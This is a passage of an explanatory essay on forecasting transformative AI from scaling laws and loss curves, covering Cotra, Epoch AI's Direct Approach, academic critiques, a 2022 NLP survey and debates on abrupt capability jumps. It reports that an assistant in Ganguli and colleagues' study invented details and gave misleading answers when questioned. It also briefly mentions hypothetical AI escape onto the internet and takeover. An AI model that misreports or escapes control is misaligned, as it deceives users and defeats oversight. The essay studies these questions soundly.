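Cotra read the result as a need for more data than she had allowed for, yet she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and brought her median forward to about 2040. Her main reason was that she now thought automating most of AI research might be enough, because the resulting systems could help automate everything else. That also made short horizons more plausible, since an AI programmer would not need to learn wholly new skills as fast as a person does. She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. The loss curves played a small part, mainly as evidence that deep learning had not "hit a wall" since her earlier forecast.

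### Human-level loss and the Direct Approach

A forecaster who sets a target loss has to decide which loss corresponds to human ability. Gwern guessed that matching human text prediction would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. He estimated that a developer would reach that amount in 2027 if the compute in the largest projects kept doubling every 3.4 months, as it had in the 2010s, or in 2038 if developers waited for the cost to fall to $1 billion.

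However, models may have reached human-level prediction long ago. In the April 2022 exchange, a commenter who corrected Gwern's units estimated that one nat per token is about a third of a bit per character. On that conversion, Chinchilla's calculated loss of 1.94 nats per token is about 0.65 bits per character, just below Gwern's 0.7 for people. The comparison is rough because the texts differ. But a model also has advantages in predicting text that have little to do with reasoning, since it retains far more than a person and can track an author's vocabulary exactly, so human-level prediction is too low a threshold for transformative AI.

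Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's Direct Approach, published at Epoch AI in 2023, estimates how close a model's loss must come to the irreducible loss before a reader can't tell its work from a human expert's. This avoids the need to measure how well people predict text. If the irreducible loss is the true unpredictability of human writing, the loss above it measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the real ones.

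1. Choose a task whose automation would be transformative, such as writing scientific papers, and the length of text over which a human judge should be unable to tell the difference. Epoch AI polled its staff, whose answers centre on about 21,000 tokens. A typical paper has about 5,600.
2. Correct for the judge's limitations. An ideal judge would know exactly how likely each token was to come from a person or from the model, and would need far less text. Epoch AI's median guess is 53 times less, or about 400 tokens.
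3. Convert this into a loss. On human text, the ideal judge gains as many nats of evidence per token as the model's loss lies above the floor. Odds of ten to one require 2.3 nats, and 2.3 spread over 400 tokens is about 0.006 nats per token.
4. Use DeepMind's equation to find the cheapest combination of size and data that brings the loss this close to the floor. With the published constants, it is about 2 × 10³⁴ operations.
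5. Compare the requirement with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms to get a date.

Epoch AI treated the compute figure as a soft upper bound, since automating good reasoning may take less compute than imitating human writing almost perfectly. It therefore moved its estimates two-sevenths of the way, in orders of magnitude, towards 10²⁵, the scale of the largest training run at the time, lowering 2 × 10³⁴ to about 4 × 10³¹. The resulting forecast gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2084 or not at all. Epoch AI presented these figures to illustrate what extrapolation implies, not as its authors' overall view.

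One objection is that irreducible loss is not human level, since a model that reached it would predict every kind of writer as well as possible, which no person can do. Epoch AI responds that its estimate is a soft upper bound, and that the true requirement should be lower because a model might become transformative well before it imitates people this closely. Models already predict text better than people, but this finding weakens Epoch AI's approach less than it weakens Gwern's yardstick, because Epoch AI compares a model's output with an expert's and does not test the expert's predictions.

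The numerical inputs are a bigger problem. The target is 0.006 nats above a floor that the 2024 refit of DeepMind's equation moved by about 0.12 nats, some twenty times that distance. Using the refitted constants in step 4 lowers the answer from 2 × 10³⁴ to about 6 × 10³¹ operations, so refitting the curve alone changes the estimate by 2.5 orders of magnitude. With the published constants, the calculation also requires nearly 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens, over half a million times the 3.2 trillion tokens of public text that one reader of Cotra's update cited. Epoch AI called its inputs highly speculative and noted that the law describes internet text, not scientific writing. It considered the correction for human judges the most subjective input.

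### Yudkowsky's attack on biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, rejected Cotra's whole method in 2021. He saw no reason why the amount of computation used by a brain, or by evolution, should indicate how much a quite different process would need. He also expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant. In 1900 nobody could build an aeroplane at any price, but by 1920 many people could, and a steady rate of improvement doesn't describe that change.

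In one test included in *Bio Anchors*, an online compilation of Scott Alexander's writing on the dispute, Yudkowsky challenged his opponents to play professional-level Go with 2006 technology and 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat a leading professional in 2016. If better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, that multiple should about make up for the missing decade of progress. Yet in 2006 researchers were only starting to publish ways of training networks with many layers.

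Cotra's estimate can be read as covering a single route to transformative AI, which is training one huge model. Epoch AI explains in its summary that this is an unusually brute-force approach, so its date can serve as a soft upper limit, because a better route would bring transformative AI sooner. Yudkowsky drew much the same conclusion and thought her dates were too late.

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, returns to the argument in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He sides with Cotra on method, arguing that no new paradigm had overturned the trends and that progress had stayed smooth enough to measure in compute. He also argues that the choice of anchor mattered less than critics supposed. Keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

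According to Alexander, Cotra went wrong on algorithmic progress, which she had based mainly on one study of image classifiers and had admitted researching least. She assumed improvements of about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's later estimate is 200%, a tripling. Tripling every year for ten years gives a factor of about 59,000, so Yudkowsky had identified a real weakness with his Go test, even though his new paradigm never arrived. With compute included, Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected a 3.6-fold improvement each year, compared with an estimated 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the newer estimates into Davidson's model in 2025, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

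At these rates, the Chinchilla correction also mattered little for the date. An extra 2.5 orders of magnitude is about four and a half years of growth at the rate Cotra and Davidson expected, and under two and a half years at the later estimate.

### What forecasters used in 2026

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model and a later one from Epoch AI set the compute requirement the way Cotra did, but added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. The forecasting group AI Futures used measurements of what models can do instead of comparisons with the brain. It forecasts when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group's original model estimated the compute this would take from time horizons, the research organisation METR's measure of how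 long a coding task models can complete. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) added coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers' work) and revenue. The group's dates became slightly earlier, and it said it was somewhat more confident in them.

Cotra's horizon length refers to the experience behind each training example, while METR's time horizon refers to how long the tasks a model can do would take people. Alexander compares the two and concludes that Cotra's shortest range is ruled out, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds and transformative AI has not arrived. But Cotra expected that skills learned over short horizons might extend to longer tasks, so a model that trained mostly on predicting the next token and can now do programming tasks that take people hours is evidence for her lower compute estimates.

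According to Alexander, current forecasts for transformative AI range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with the later dates coming mainly from people who expect the present approach to fail. A loss curve cannot settle this disagreement, which depends on whether continued improvement in prediction, coding and revenue leads to systems that can do the other work transformative AI would have to do.

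## The academic case that a loss fit does not measure ability

Forecasters argued about how to turn a loss into a date. Many academic researchers objected to an earlier step, because they did not think that loss measures ability. They had four main reasons, and answering one does not answer the others. Only one of the reasons involves doubt about whether loss will keep falling.

### Loss averages over every token

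Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, or depend on grammar and style. The few that take reasoning, such as the result of a sum or the name of the culprit at the end of a detective story, contribute little to the average loss. The loss can therefore fall without any improvement on those tokens.

Suppose that one token in a thousand requires reasoning, and that a model raises the probability it gives the right answer on that token from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by 4.5 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045. The model could get the same reduction by raising its probability on each of the other 999 tokens by under half a percent, for example from 50% to 50.2%, which no user would notice. The calculated gap in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher is about 13 times as large, and it does not show which tokens improved.

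The NLP researcher who debated Finnveden in 2020 made a version of this objection, arguing that the hard cases may be too rare for a model to learn them in training. In *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised the related objection that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word, while users care about which new abilities appear, and no known law governs those.

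The best reply is Gwern's, that once the easy gains run out, later reductions in loss have to come from the hard tokens. This has some sound mathematical support. No model can predict better on average than the true probabilities do, so the excess over the irreducible loss is a sum of shortfalls, none of them negative. If that excess is ε and reasoning tokens are a share f of the text, their average excess can be at most ε / f. As ε approaches zero, the model's predictions on the reasoning tokens must approach the best possible.

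At the losses of real models, however, this limit is too loose to rule out failure on reasoning. Chinchilla's excess loss was about 0.25 nats under the 2022 equation. If one token in a thousand takes reasoning, the formula allows an average excess of 250 nats on each of those tokens, while a model that gives the right answer a probability of 1% has a loss of only 4.6 nats. Even the Direct Approach's target, 0.006 nats above the floor, would allow an average excess of 6 nats. Gwern's reply therefore also depends on models learning the easy things first and having nearly finished with them, which an average loss cannot confirm. Researchers would have to measure the loss on hard tokens separately or test the model on tasks.

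### A fitted curve without a theory

The best-known statement of the second objection is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in the magazine Nautilus. Marcus compares scaling laws to Moore's law, the trend in chip production that held for decades and then arguably began to slow. He argues that scaling laws are observations that "might not hold forever", rather than universal laws like gravity. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that without a theory, nobody can work out in advance where the fit will fail.

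The comparison with Moore's law also suggests the best reply, since that trend had no theory to guarantee it either, and people who planned around it were right for decades. The 2020 curve had held over eight orders of magnitude in compute, which is a fair reason to expect it to hold for one or two more. Marcus's objection is much stronger against long extrapolations. The Direct Approach's figure of 2 × 10³⁴ operations was about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run of its time, and a good past fit can't justify much confidence that far out. Even if Marcus is right, though, the fit gives no reason to expect progress to halt.

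Marcus did argue that a halt might be near. He cited research from DeepMind and elsewhere on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper's conclusion that larger models of this kind were more fluent but no more trustworthy. These findings are better evidence for another claim in the essay, that the quantities which had scaled did not capture "genuine comprehension", since none of them shows a bend in the loss curve. His own example also supports this claim. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it with the person drinking the mixture and dying. The failure is striking, but a single prompt to a single model shows little about how such failures change with scale.

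His remedy was to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit rules that ordinary software applies to variables. As evidence, he described a 2021 contest to write programs that play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, so players cannot memorise the board. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by a score of three to one. The result suggests that neural networks of the time coped badly with novelty, but the contest did not test much larger networks.

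Marcus has since restated the case several times. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he went through the essay line by line and granted that scaling had "undeniably helped", but said it had not solved the problems he had listed. In another post, nearly three years after the essay, he stated its key claim more narrowly, saying that adding data and compute to existing designs would not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability) and that scaling laws were only empirical generalisations. He repeated the 2022 argument in an article for Fortune (2025) but acknowledged that the laws had seemed to hold for a while.

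An interviewer for Communications of the ACM, a computing journal, remarked to Marcus that several people in the field now saw diminishing returns, and Marcus claimed the phrase as his own, from 2022. But the scaling law included diminishing returns in loss from the beginning. Diminishing returns are evidence against the forecasters only if they also appear in the abilities people care about.

### Predicting form and understanding meaning

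The third objection is the most philosophical. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system which learns only from text has no way to learn what the text means. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs, each matching an expression with a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. A language model's training data contains many expressions but no intents, so they argue that the model cannot learn which goes with which. They add that the quantity of text is irrelevant, so if they are right, no amount of scaling could meet the objection.

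"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates the argument with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies without seeing anything the messages refer to. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the two. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the remaining person sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can offer only vague praise, because it has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. When she is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it cannot help her.

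A second thought experiment replaces English with Java, a programming language. A model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees a program run, and then has to predict what a program would output. Bender and Koller's point is that this test is plainly unfair. Colleagues had replied that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that specify the output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accept that these would supply some of the missing link to meaning, but only if the learner's developer had equipped it to recognise them. That condition seems unnecessary, because when a model is predicting the text of a unit test, its loss rises if it predicts the wrong output, whether or not anyone has told it what a unit test is. Web text contains many such partial links, including worked sums and captions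 that describe pictures.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would sooner or later fail, because people constantly say new things and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, and none of its five answers would have helped. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals" and got seven, six, ten and five, along with one reply that gave no number. They argued that this sum was beyond any model trained purely on text. GPT-3, released the same year, could do such sums. Gwern's explanation of why a model would learn a method instead of memorising is a direct answer to the point about infinite memory.

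This failure does not refute the definition, because under that definition no test score can show that a text-only model understands anything. Bender and Koller accept that if models trained only on text came to translate as well as those trained on paired translations, accurate translation would not require understanding. A forecaster can likewise argue that dangerous capability does not require understanding, since a program that writes code to break into a computer does the same harm whether or not it understands the code.

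Their most useful evidence for forecasting is therefore about how models get their scores. They cite two studies of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. On a test of reasoning about arguments, BERT's good score fell to chance after researchers added negated copies of the questions, so that particular words no longer indicated the answer. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT had relied on overlapping words, and it scored well below chance on examples designed to make that shortcut fail. These results show that a model can score well by using a shortcut instead of the ability being tested. However, BERT had received extra training on each test, so Finnveden's reply about few-shot models applies here too.

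The argument is also limited to systems that learn only by predicting text. Bender and Koller agree that a system trained with images, or with data about how people respond, might learn some meaning. Developers now train most leading models partly on images, human ratings and the results of running code, so the original argument no longer covers them.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, applied the distinction to the growth of language models. They accepted that larger models scored better, and expected developers to keep enlarging them as long as size and performance rose together, but denied that this brought anyone closer to machines that understand language. They described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that strings together forms it has seen according to how they tend to combine. They also worried that researchers were wasting effort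 on these models instead of working on methods designed to capture meaning. About 26% of the papers they sampled from the main NLP conferences since 2018 cited BERT.

### Benchmarks and the abilities in their names

Even a perfect relation between loss and benchmark scores would not show what the scores measure. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that popular benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning that they do not represent what researchers claim to measure. They compare these benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world but holds an arbitrary collection.

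Raji and colleagues' main language example is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English tasks. Its designers collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and discarded many for practical reasons, such as licensing, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. They kept two tasks on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference. Raji and colleagues point out that the designers did not derive this list from a theory of what understanding language involves, and that it leaves out pragmatics (how context affects meaning) and the proper handling of negation. Good results show that a model can generalise across these tasks, which is a real achievement but much less than general language understanding.

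ImageNet, the best-known benchmark in image recognition, has similar problems. Its designers took their categories from a dictionary-like database that linguists had built for another purpose. In one version, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. A model can do well on these pictures and badly on what most of the world's people see. Overstated claims about benchmarks also reach the public. When a Microsoft model passed the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, in January 2021, the company called it an important milestone toward general AI.

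Averaging makes the scores even harder to interpret. Raji and colleagues quote Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher, who observed that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises but not someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat. The same percentage can mean different things on different tests, and an average hides this. The criticism applies to Finnveden's forecast, which relied on such an average.

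Raji and colleagues think benchmarks are useful for concrete, well-defined tasks, which is how speech recognition and translation researchers used them when they adopted the format in the 1980s. For broader abilities, they recommend other methods, including tests designed to provoke failure, analysis of errors and separate results for different groups of people. In their view, adding more tasks to a general benchmark would not make it a complete test of those abilities.

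A forecaster can answer that prediction does not need construct validity. A doctor can use a blood test to estimate the risk of a heart attack, even though the test does not measure heart attacks, because decades of records connect the results with heart attacks. Similarly, arbitrary tasks could be a good guide to general ability if the systems that do well on them also do well elsewhere. Bender and Koller had made a similar point a year before Bender joined Raji in criticising GLUE. They wrote that researchers should test models on many tasks because meaning does not depend on the task, and they called SuperGLUE a good step in that direction. But in 2021 nobody had comparable evidence connecting benchmark scores with performance in the world, so the burden of proof was on the forecasters.

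### A divided field

Not all academic researchers shared these doubts, and some had studied scaling before OpenAI's paper. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, which found that error falls as a power of the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Some of these curves tracked the error rate on the task itself, so improvement was also regular on measures other than next-token loss. In a 2019 study led from MIT, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues used results from small models to predict the error of larger ones.

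*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford report with more than 100 contributors, treats emergence and homogenisation as the two main features of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Emergence here means that a behaviour arises from training without anyone having designed it. This is broader than the sense in which an ability is missing from small models and present in large ones. *Foundation models in brief* (Schneider, 2022) gives the usual example, in-context learning, which few-shot tests rely on. This example supports the forecasters' view that scale can produce important new abilities, but it also supports the sceptics, because the smooth loss curve had not indicated that it would appear.

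Homogenisation means that many products depend on the same few models. A flaw in one model can then cause the same failure in every product built on it, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that its developers have a greater duty of care than other developers. That conclusion depends on how widely people use the models, so it would hold even if scaling stopped.

Samuel Bowman, an NLP researcher at New York University, warned against too much scepticism in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). He argued that researchers often cited the failures of older and weaker models as if they applied to current ones. He thought a field that understates what its systems can do will be slower to prepare for the harm they could cause. The octopus paper's remark about simple addition illustrates this risk, because it based a claim about all language models on tests of one that would soon be out of date.

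### What NLP researchers believed in 2022

Bowman also helped run the survey reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which asked researchers whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements and what share of their colleagues they expected to agree. In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, 480 people completed it. The published percentages cover the 327 who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years.

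| Statement, in short | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Text-only tests can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |

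The first row shows the largest gap in the survey between what researchers believed and what they predicted their colleagues believed. They thought nearly three times as many of their colleagues had faith in scaling as actually did. Some of the gap may come from the format. Respondents predicted by choosing one of five ranges, and Michael and colleagues counted each choice as the midpoint of its range, so unsure respondents who chose the middle range pulled the average towards 50%. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this effect, but it can hardly explain a 30-point gap.

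The statement that 17% agreed with covers any important problem in NLP and any resources that could exist this century, so a person could reject it and still expect scaling to solve most problems or to produce something dangerous. But 57% agreed with a statement closer to the forecasters' claims, that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI. The field was evenly split on the third objection, about form and meaning.

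The sample can show that these views were common among active NLP researchers, but not exactly how common. About 6,300 people met the publication requirement, and the 5% who took part were self-selected. Random error on the 17% would be about four points either way, but bias is a bigger worry. People in the United States were 58% of respondents but 35% of the membership of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional body. Researchers in China were 3% of respondents and 9% of members. Students were also underrepresented, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter.

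At least one of these biases probably raised the measured support for scaling. In the United States, 61% of respondents said that text-only models could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe, and people who said so were also more likely to believe in scaling. Support for scaling might therefore have been below 17% in a more representative sample.

### Doubts about scaling and fears of catastrophe

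In the same survey, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 17% thought scaling would be enough, so at least 19%, more than half of those who thought such a catastrophe plausible, did not also think scaling would be enough. These figures are approximate because each percentage leaves out the few people who did not take a side. Someone can call a catastrophe plausible without being very worried about it, but some respondents said they had disagreed only because nuclear war was too strong a comparison, so Michael and colleagues think 36% understates how many were seriously worried.

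Their analysis of which opinions went together also suggests that respondents had more than one reason for this fear. Belief in catastrophic risk tended to accompany belief in progress towards AGI, as a forecaster would expect. But they also found it in a separate cluster, which they labelled "Deep Learning Pessimism", along with the views that most NLP research is of dubious value and that work on explaining models is on the wrong track. The cluster accounts for only 5% of the variation in answers, so it is a tendency rather than a distinct group of respondents. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely to fear a catastrophe. Michael and colleagues suggest that the harm AI already does to these groups may have made them doubt that anyone will manage a more powerful technology well.

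In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and colleagues argue that fluent text without understanding is hazardous because readers assume there is a mind behind it. They describe how extremists could use GPT-3 to fill recruitment forums with apparently like-minded members, and how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Some risks grow with model size, since larger models are more prone to reveal personal information from their training data. Most of these harms are smaller than the ones alignment researchers had in mind, but none depends on a model understanding anything or on the loss continuing to fall.

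## The case that smooth loss curves hide dangerous surprises

Academic critics discount the forecasts because a loss curve does not show which abilities a model will have. Many alignment researchers accept the same point but see it as a reason to worry. Developers have good reason to pay for a larger model because they can predict that it will be better overall. But they may release something harmful without knowing it, because they cannot predict everything the model will be able to do.

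*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) makes the fullest case for this position. The team worked at Anthropic, which develops large language models, and included Kaplan and McCandlish, the first two names on the 2020 scaling-law paper. They published at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, where *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* had appeared a year earlier. They thanked Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote that paper, for comments on their drafts.

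### How predictable loss attracts investment

With a scaling law, a developer knows in advance how much it will cost to reach a given loss. Lower loss tends to go with better task scores on average, so the developer can expect spending more to produce a better product. Most speculative research offers no such assurance, and Ganguli and colleagues argue that this predictability makes large models unusually easy to justify to investors and managers.

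"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" tests language models of different sizes on film recommendations. Each model was given a person's age, gender, occupation and past film ratings, and had to predict how that person would rate another film from 1 to 5. The typical error fell steadily with size, from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. Predicting each film's average rating gives an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system had reached 0.82. By extending the trend, the paper estimates that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, over 4,000 times as many as GPT-3. A developer could use this estimate to decide against investing in a larger model for film recommendations.

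Between GPT-3's release in May 2020 and January 2022, organisations in the United States, China, South Korea, Israel and the United Kingdom announced nine more models with over 100 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues expected more to follow, partly because companies wanted the prestige and scientific opportunities, and expected developers to release them despite the possible harm.

### Jumps, untested abilities and unreliable answers

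A model can improve smoothly on average while improving suddenly on one task, because any single task is a tiny part of what it predicts. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season. They give three examples of abrupt improvement.

| Task and model | Smaller versions | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 | Under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
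| MMLU exam questions, Gopher | Under 30% below 6 billion | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing programs that solve a problem, a Google model | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

The addition result is the most convincing. On MMLU, the larger model is more than 45 times the size of the smaller ones, so the score could have risen suddenly or steadily in between. The programming score doubled when the model doubled in size, but it rose by only seven points. Ganguli and colleagues had no systematic count, but they say that, in their experience, jumps occur in a minority of tasks and are not especially rare.

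Ganguli and colleagues argue that jumps aren't the only source of surprise, because people can give a language model almost any input, and some of its abilities stay unknown until somebody asks for them. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found ways to make it discuss anything they liked. The researchers then tested their own models on predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, a task they think no language model should do. They used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared the models with COMPAS, a program that scores this risk.

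After seeing 50 labelled cases, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. It was also biased. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, it wrongly predicted that they would 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones when the prompt mentioned race, and 1.5 times as often when it did not. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. The model made fewer of these errors than COMPAS for both groups, at 30% for Black defendants and 12.6% for white ones, compared with 45% and 24%. (The model's two rates imply a ratio of about 2.4, so they do not quite match the published 2.21.)

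The model's accuracy on this task rose gradually with size. The ability was a surprise only because nobody had designed the model for it or had reason to look for it. A later objection, described in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, is that many apparent jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Even if better scoring removed every jump, models would still have abilities that nobody had tested.

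The outputs are hard to predict too. When the researchers asked an assistant based on a 50-billion-parameter model to say something offensive, it instead listed offences by other AI systems and made up some of the details. When they asked if it was sure, it gave misleading answers. They also found that larger models wrote more toxic text, but this supports their thesis less strongly, because toxicity increased smoothly with size and a developer could have extrapolated it, like the film ratings.

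### Proposals that need no date

Ganguli and colleagues make five proposals.

- Governments should give academic researchers cheap or free access to large-scale computing, since few universities can afford to study the largest models. Training a model like GPT-3 cost roughly $1 million to $10 million, far less than the $5 billion spent on the Large Hadron Collider.
- Developers should invest in red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave before its release, and publish their methods. They could also pay outsiders who find repeatable ways of breaking a system.
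- Companies should experiment with oversight that gives outsiders some power over release decisions, for example by letting a board elect members to represent civil society. Governments should support independent auditing.
- Funders should pay for better evaluation tools, particularly ones that search for new abilities instead of repeating a fixed set of questions.
- Researchers should study how often abrupt jumps occur, on what kinds of task, and whether anything gives warning of them.

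Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a two-page policy memo, repeats the same five proposals. Anthropic was building these models, so it had an interest in remedies that let development continue. The proposals are still sensible given the paper's own evidence, and none of them requires anyone to know when a dangerous ability will appear.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and Gwern on smooth trends

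Alignment researchers disagreed about how much they could learn from the smooth trends. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), where Yudkowsky works, published a conversation on 22 November in which he and Christiano discussed takeoff, the period in which AI would go from useful to far more capable than people. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, with AI having large effects on the economy well before it surpassed people at everything. Yudkowsky thought a sudden leap was more likely. Alexander (2022) recounts in *Yudkowsky contra Christiano on AI takeoff speeds* that Yudkowsky compared this leap to the arrival of the nuclear bomb.

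In an online discussion of GPT-3, one participant used a graph of language models' prediction error on the Penn Treebank to argue that the model had not been much of a surprise, since it was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern objected that this was a precise answer to the wrong question, because the error alone does not show that a model at 0.80 bits per character will be useful while one at 0.90 will be largely useless. He imagined asking a forecaster at what error a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, which ability would appear next, and how much money a further improvement would earn. The forecaster could only extend the trend line, which would not answer any of these questions.

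Gwern argued that extrapolation works better in Go because a player's Elo rating measures the ability to win, which is what players want. He would also extrapolate a similar rating for the ability to take over the world if one existed and rose smoothly, but none exists, and the nearest substitutes, scores on individual tasks, are very jumpy. He suspected that loss looks smooth because it averages hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs. Although he was one of the strongest believers in scaling, he thought loss provided almost no information about the stages before human-level intelligence.

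Yudkowsky agreed with him, writing that someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets might know where on the curve each dangerous ability appears, but that nobody has seen it happen even once.

The gradualists had good replies. They argued that researchers usually extrapolate scores on tasks they care about, not raw prediction error, and that some measures of quality do follow loss closely. When Google asked people to rate whether its chatbot's answers were sensible and specific, the ratings improved almost in a straight line as prediction error fell. The participant with the graph accepted that arithmetic might be an exception but expected such cases to be rare. He also found it suspicious that the things said to jump were always hard to measure, and asked Gwern's side to name a measurable jump in advance.

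Christiano made the same demand of Yudkowsky, and they eventually found a disagreement. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano began below 4% and moved to 8% after looking through ten years of past problems. He said the prediction was hard to take from a trend line because theorem-proving systems were at too early a stage to extrapolate that far. Christiano, the gradualist, therefore relied largely on judgement for the one specific milestone they could find, much as Gwern would have expected.

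### A sceptic on LessWrong

Four days after MIRI published the conversation, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist posted *larger language models may disappoint you* on LessWrong, as an unfinished draft from that July. Nostalgebraist accepts that loss will keep falling and that a low enough loss would require a large share of human abilities, and disputes only that models will get smarter fast enough to matter. A noticeable gain might take ten times more compute or 100 orders of magnitude more, and the loss curve does not show which.

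Nostalgebraist also argues that abilities should grow gradually because of how the loss is calculated. Raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, while raising it from 50% to 51% lowers it by only 0.02. Training therefore rewards a model most for improving where it is worst. The model should become passable at everything early and then improve slowly, for example from seeming to understand 10% of the time to 11%.

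Some apparent jumps may also come from the test. OpenAI researchers reported that models with 100 million parameters thought every US president was George Washington, and that it took about 3 billion to get the order right. Nostalgebraist gave smaller models a plain list of presidents to continue and looked at their ten most likely guesses for each name. The right answer was often among them, though not first, so the knowledge had been growing before the question-and-answer test could detect it.

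If nostalgebraist is right, a dangerous ability would probably show early signs in smaller models. But nostalgebraist also argues that prompting badly underestimates what models can do, because training a model to imitate text doesn't train it to show its full ability. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, prompted GPT-3 did only about as well as a BERT model 500 times smaller that had extra training on the task. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than it appeared when prompted, or its extra size had added very little. In the first case, Ganguli and colleagues were right to worry about abilities that nobody had found.

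By the time the draft appeared, nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed it, and conceded in an added note that its picture of gradual improvement had ignored BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests for language models. The BIG-bench organisers had presented early results in May 2021, in which performance improved smoothly on two tasks and suddenly on two others, at around 100 billion parameters.

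### Steinhardt's argument from past surprises

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley academic who works on alignment, made a broader case for expecting surprises. *More Is Different for AI*, the introduction to a series of his posts from early 2022, contrasts an engineering approach to AI risk, which relies on observed trends, with a philosophical approach, which relies more on thought experiments. Steinhardt started mostly on the engineering side, and he estimated that the median machine learning researcher had roughly no sympathy for the philosophical approach.

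*Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (Steinhardt, 2022) takes its theme from a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that a change in quantity can become a change in kind. A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed closely together starts a nuclear reaction. Steinhardt calls any such change emergence, whether sudden or gradual. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses a stricter definition from complexity science, under which a jump in a test score would not be enough, because the new properties must also allow a simpler description of the system.

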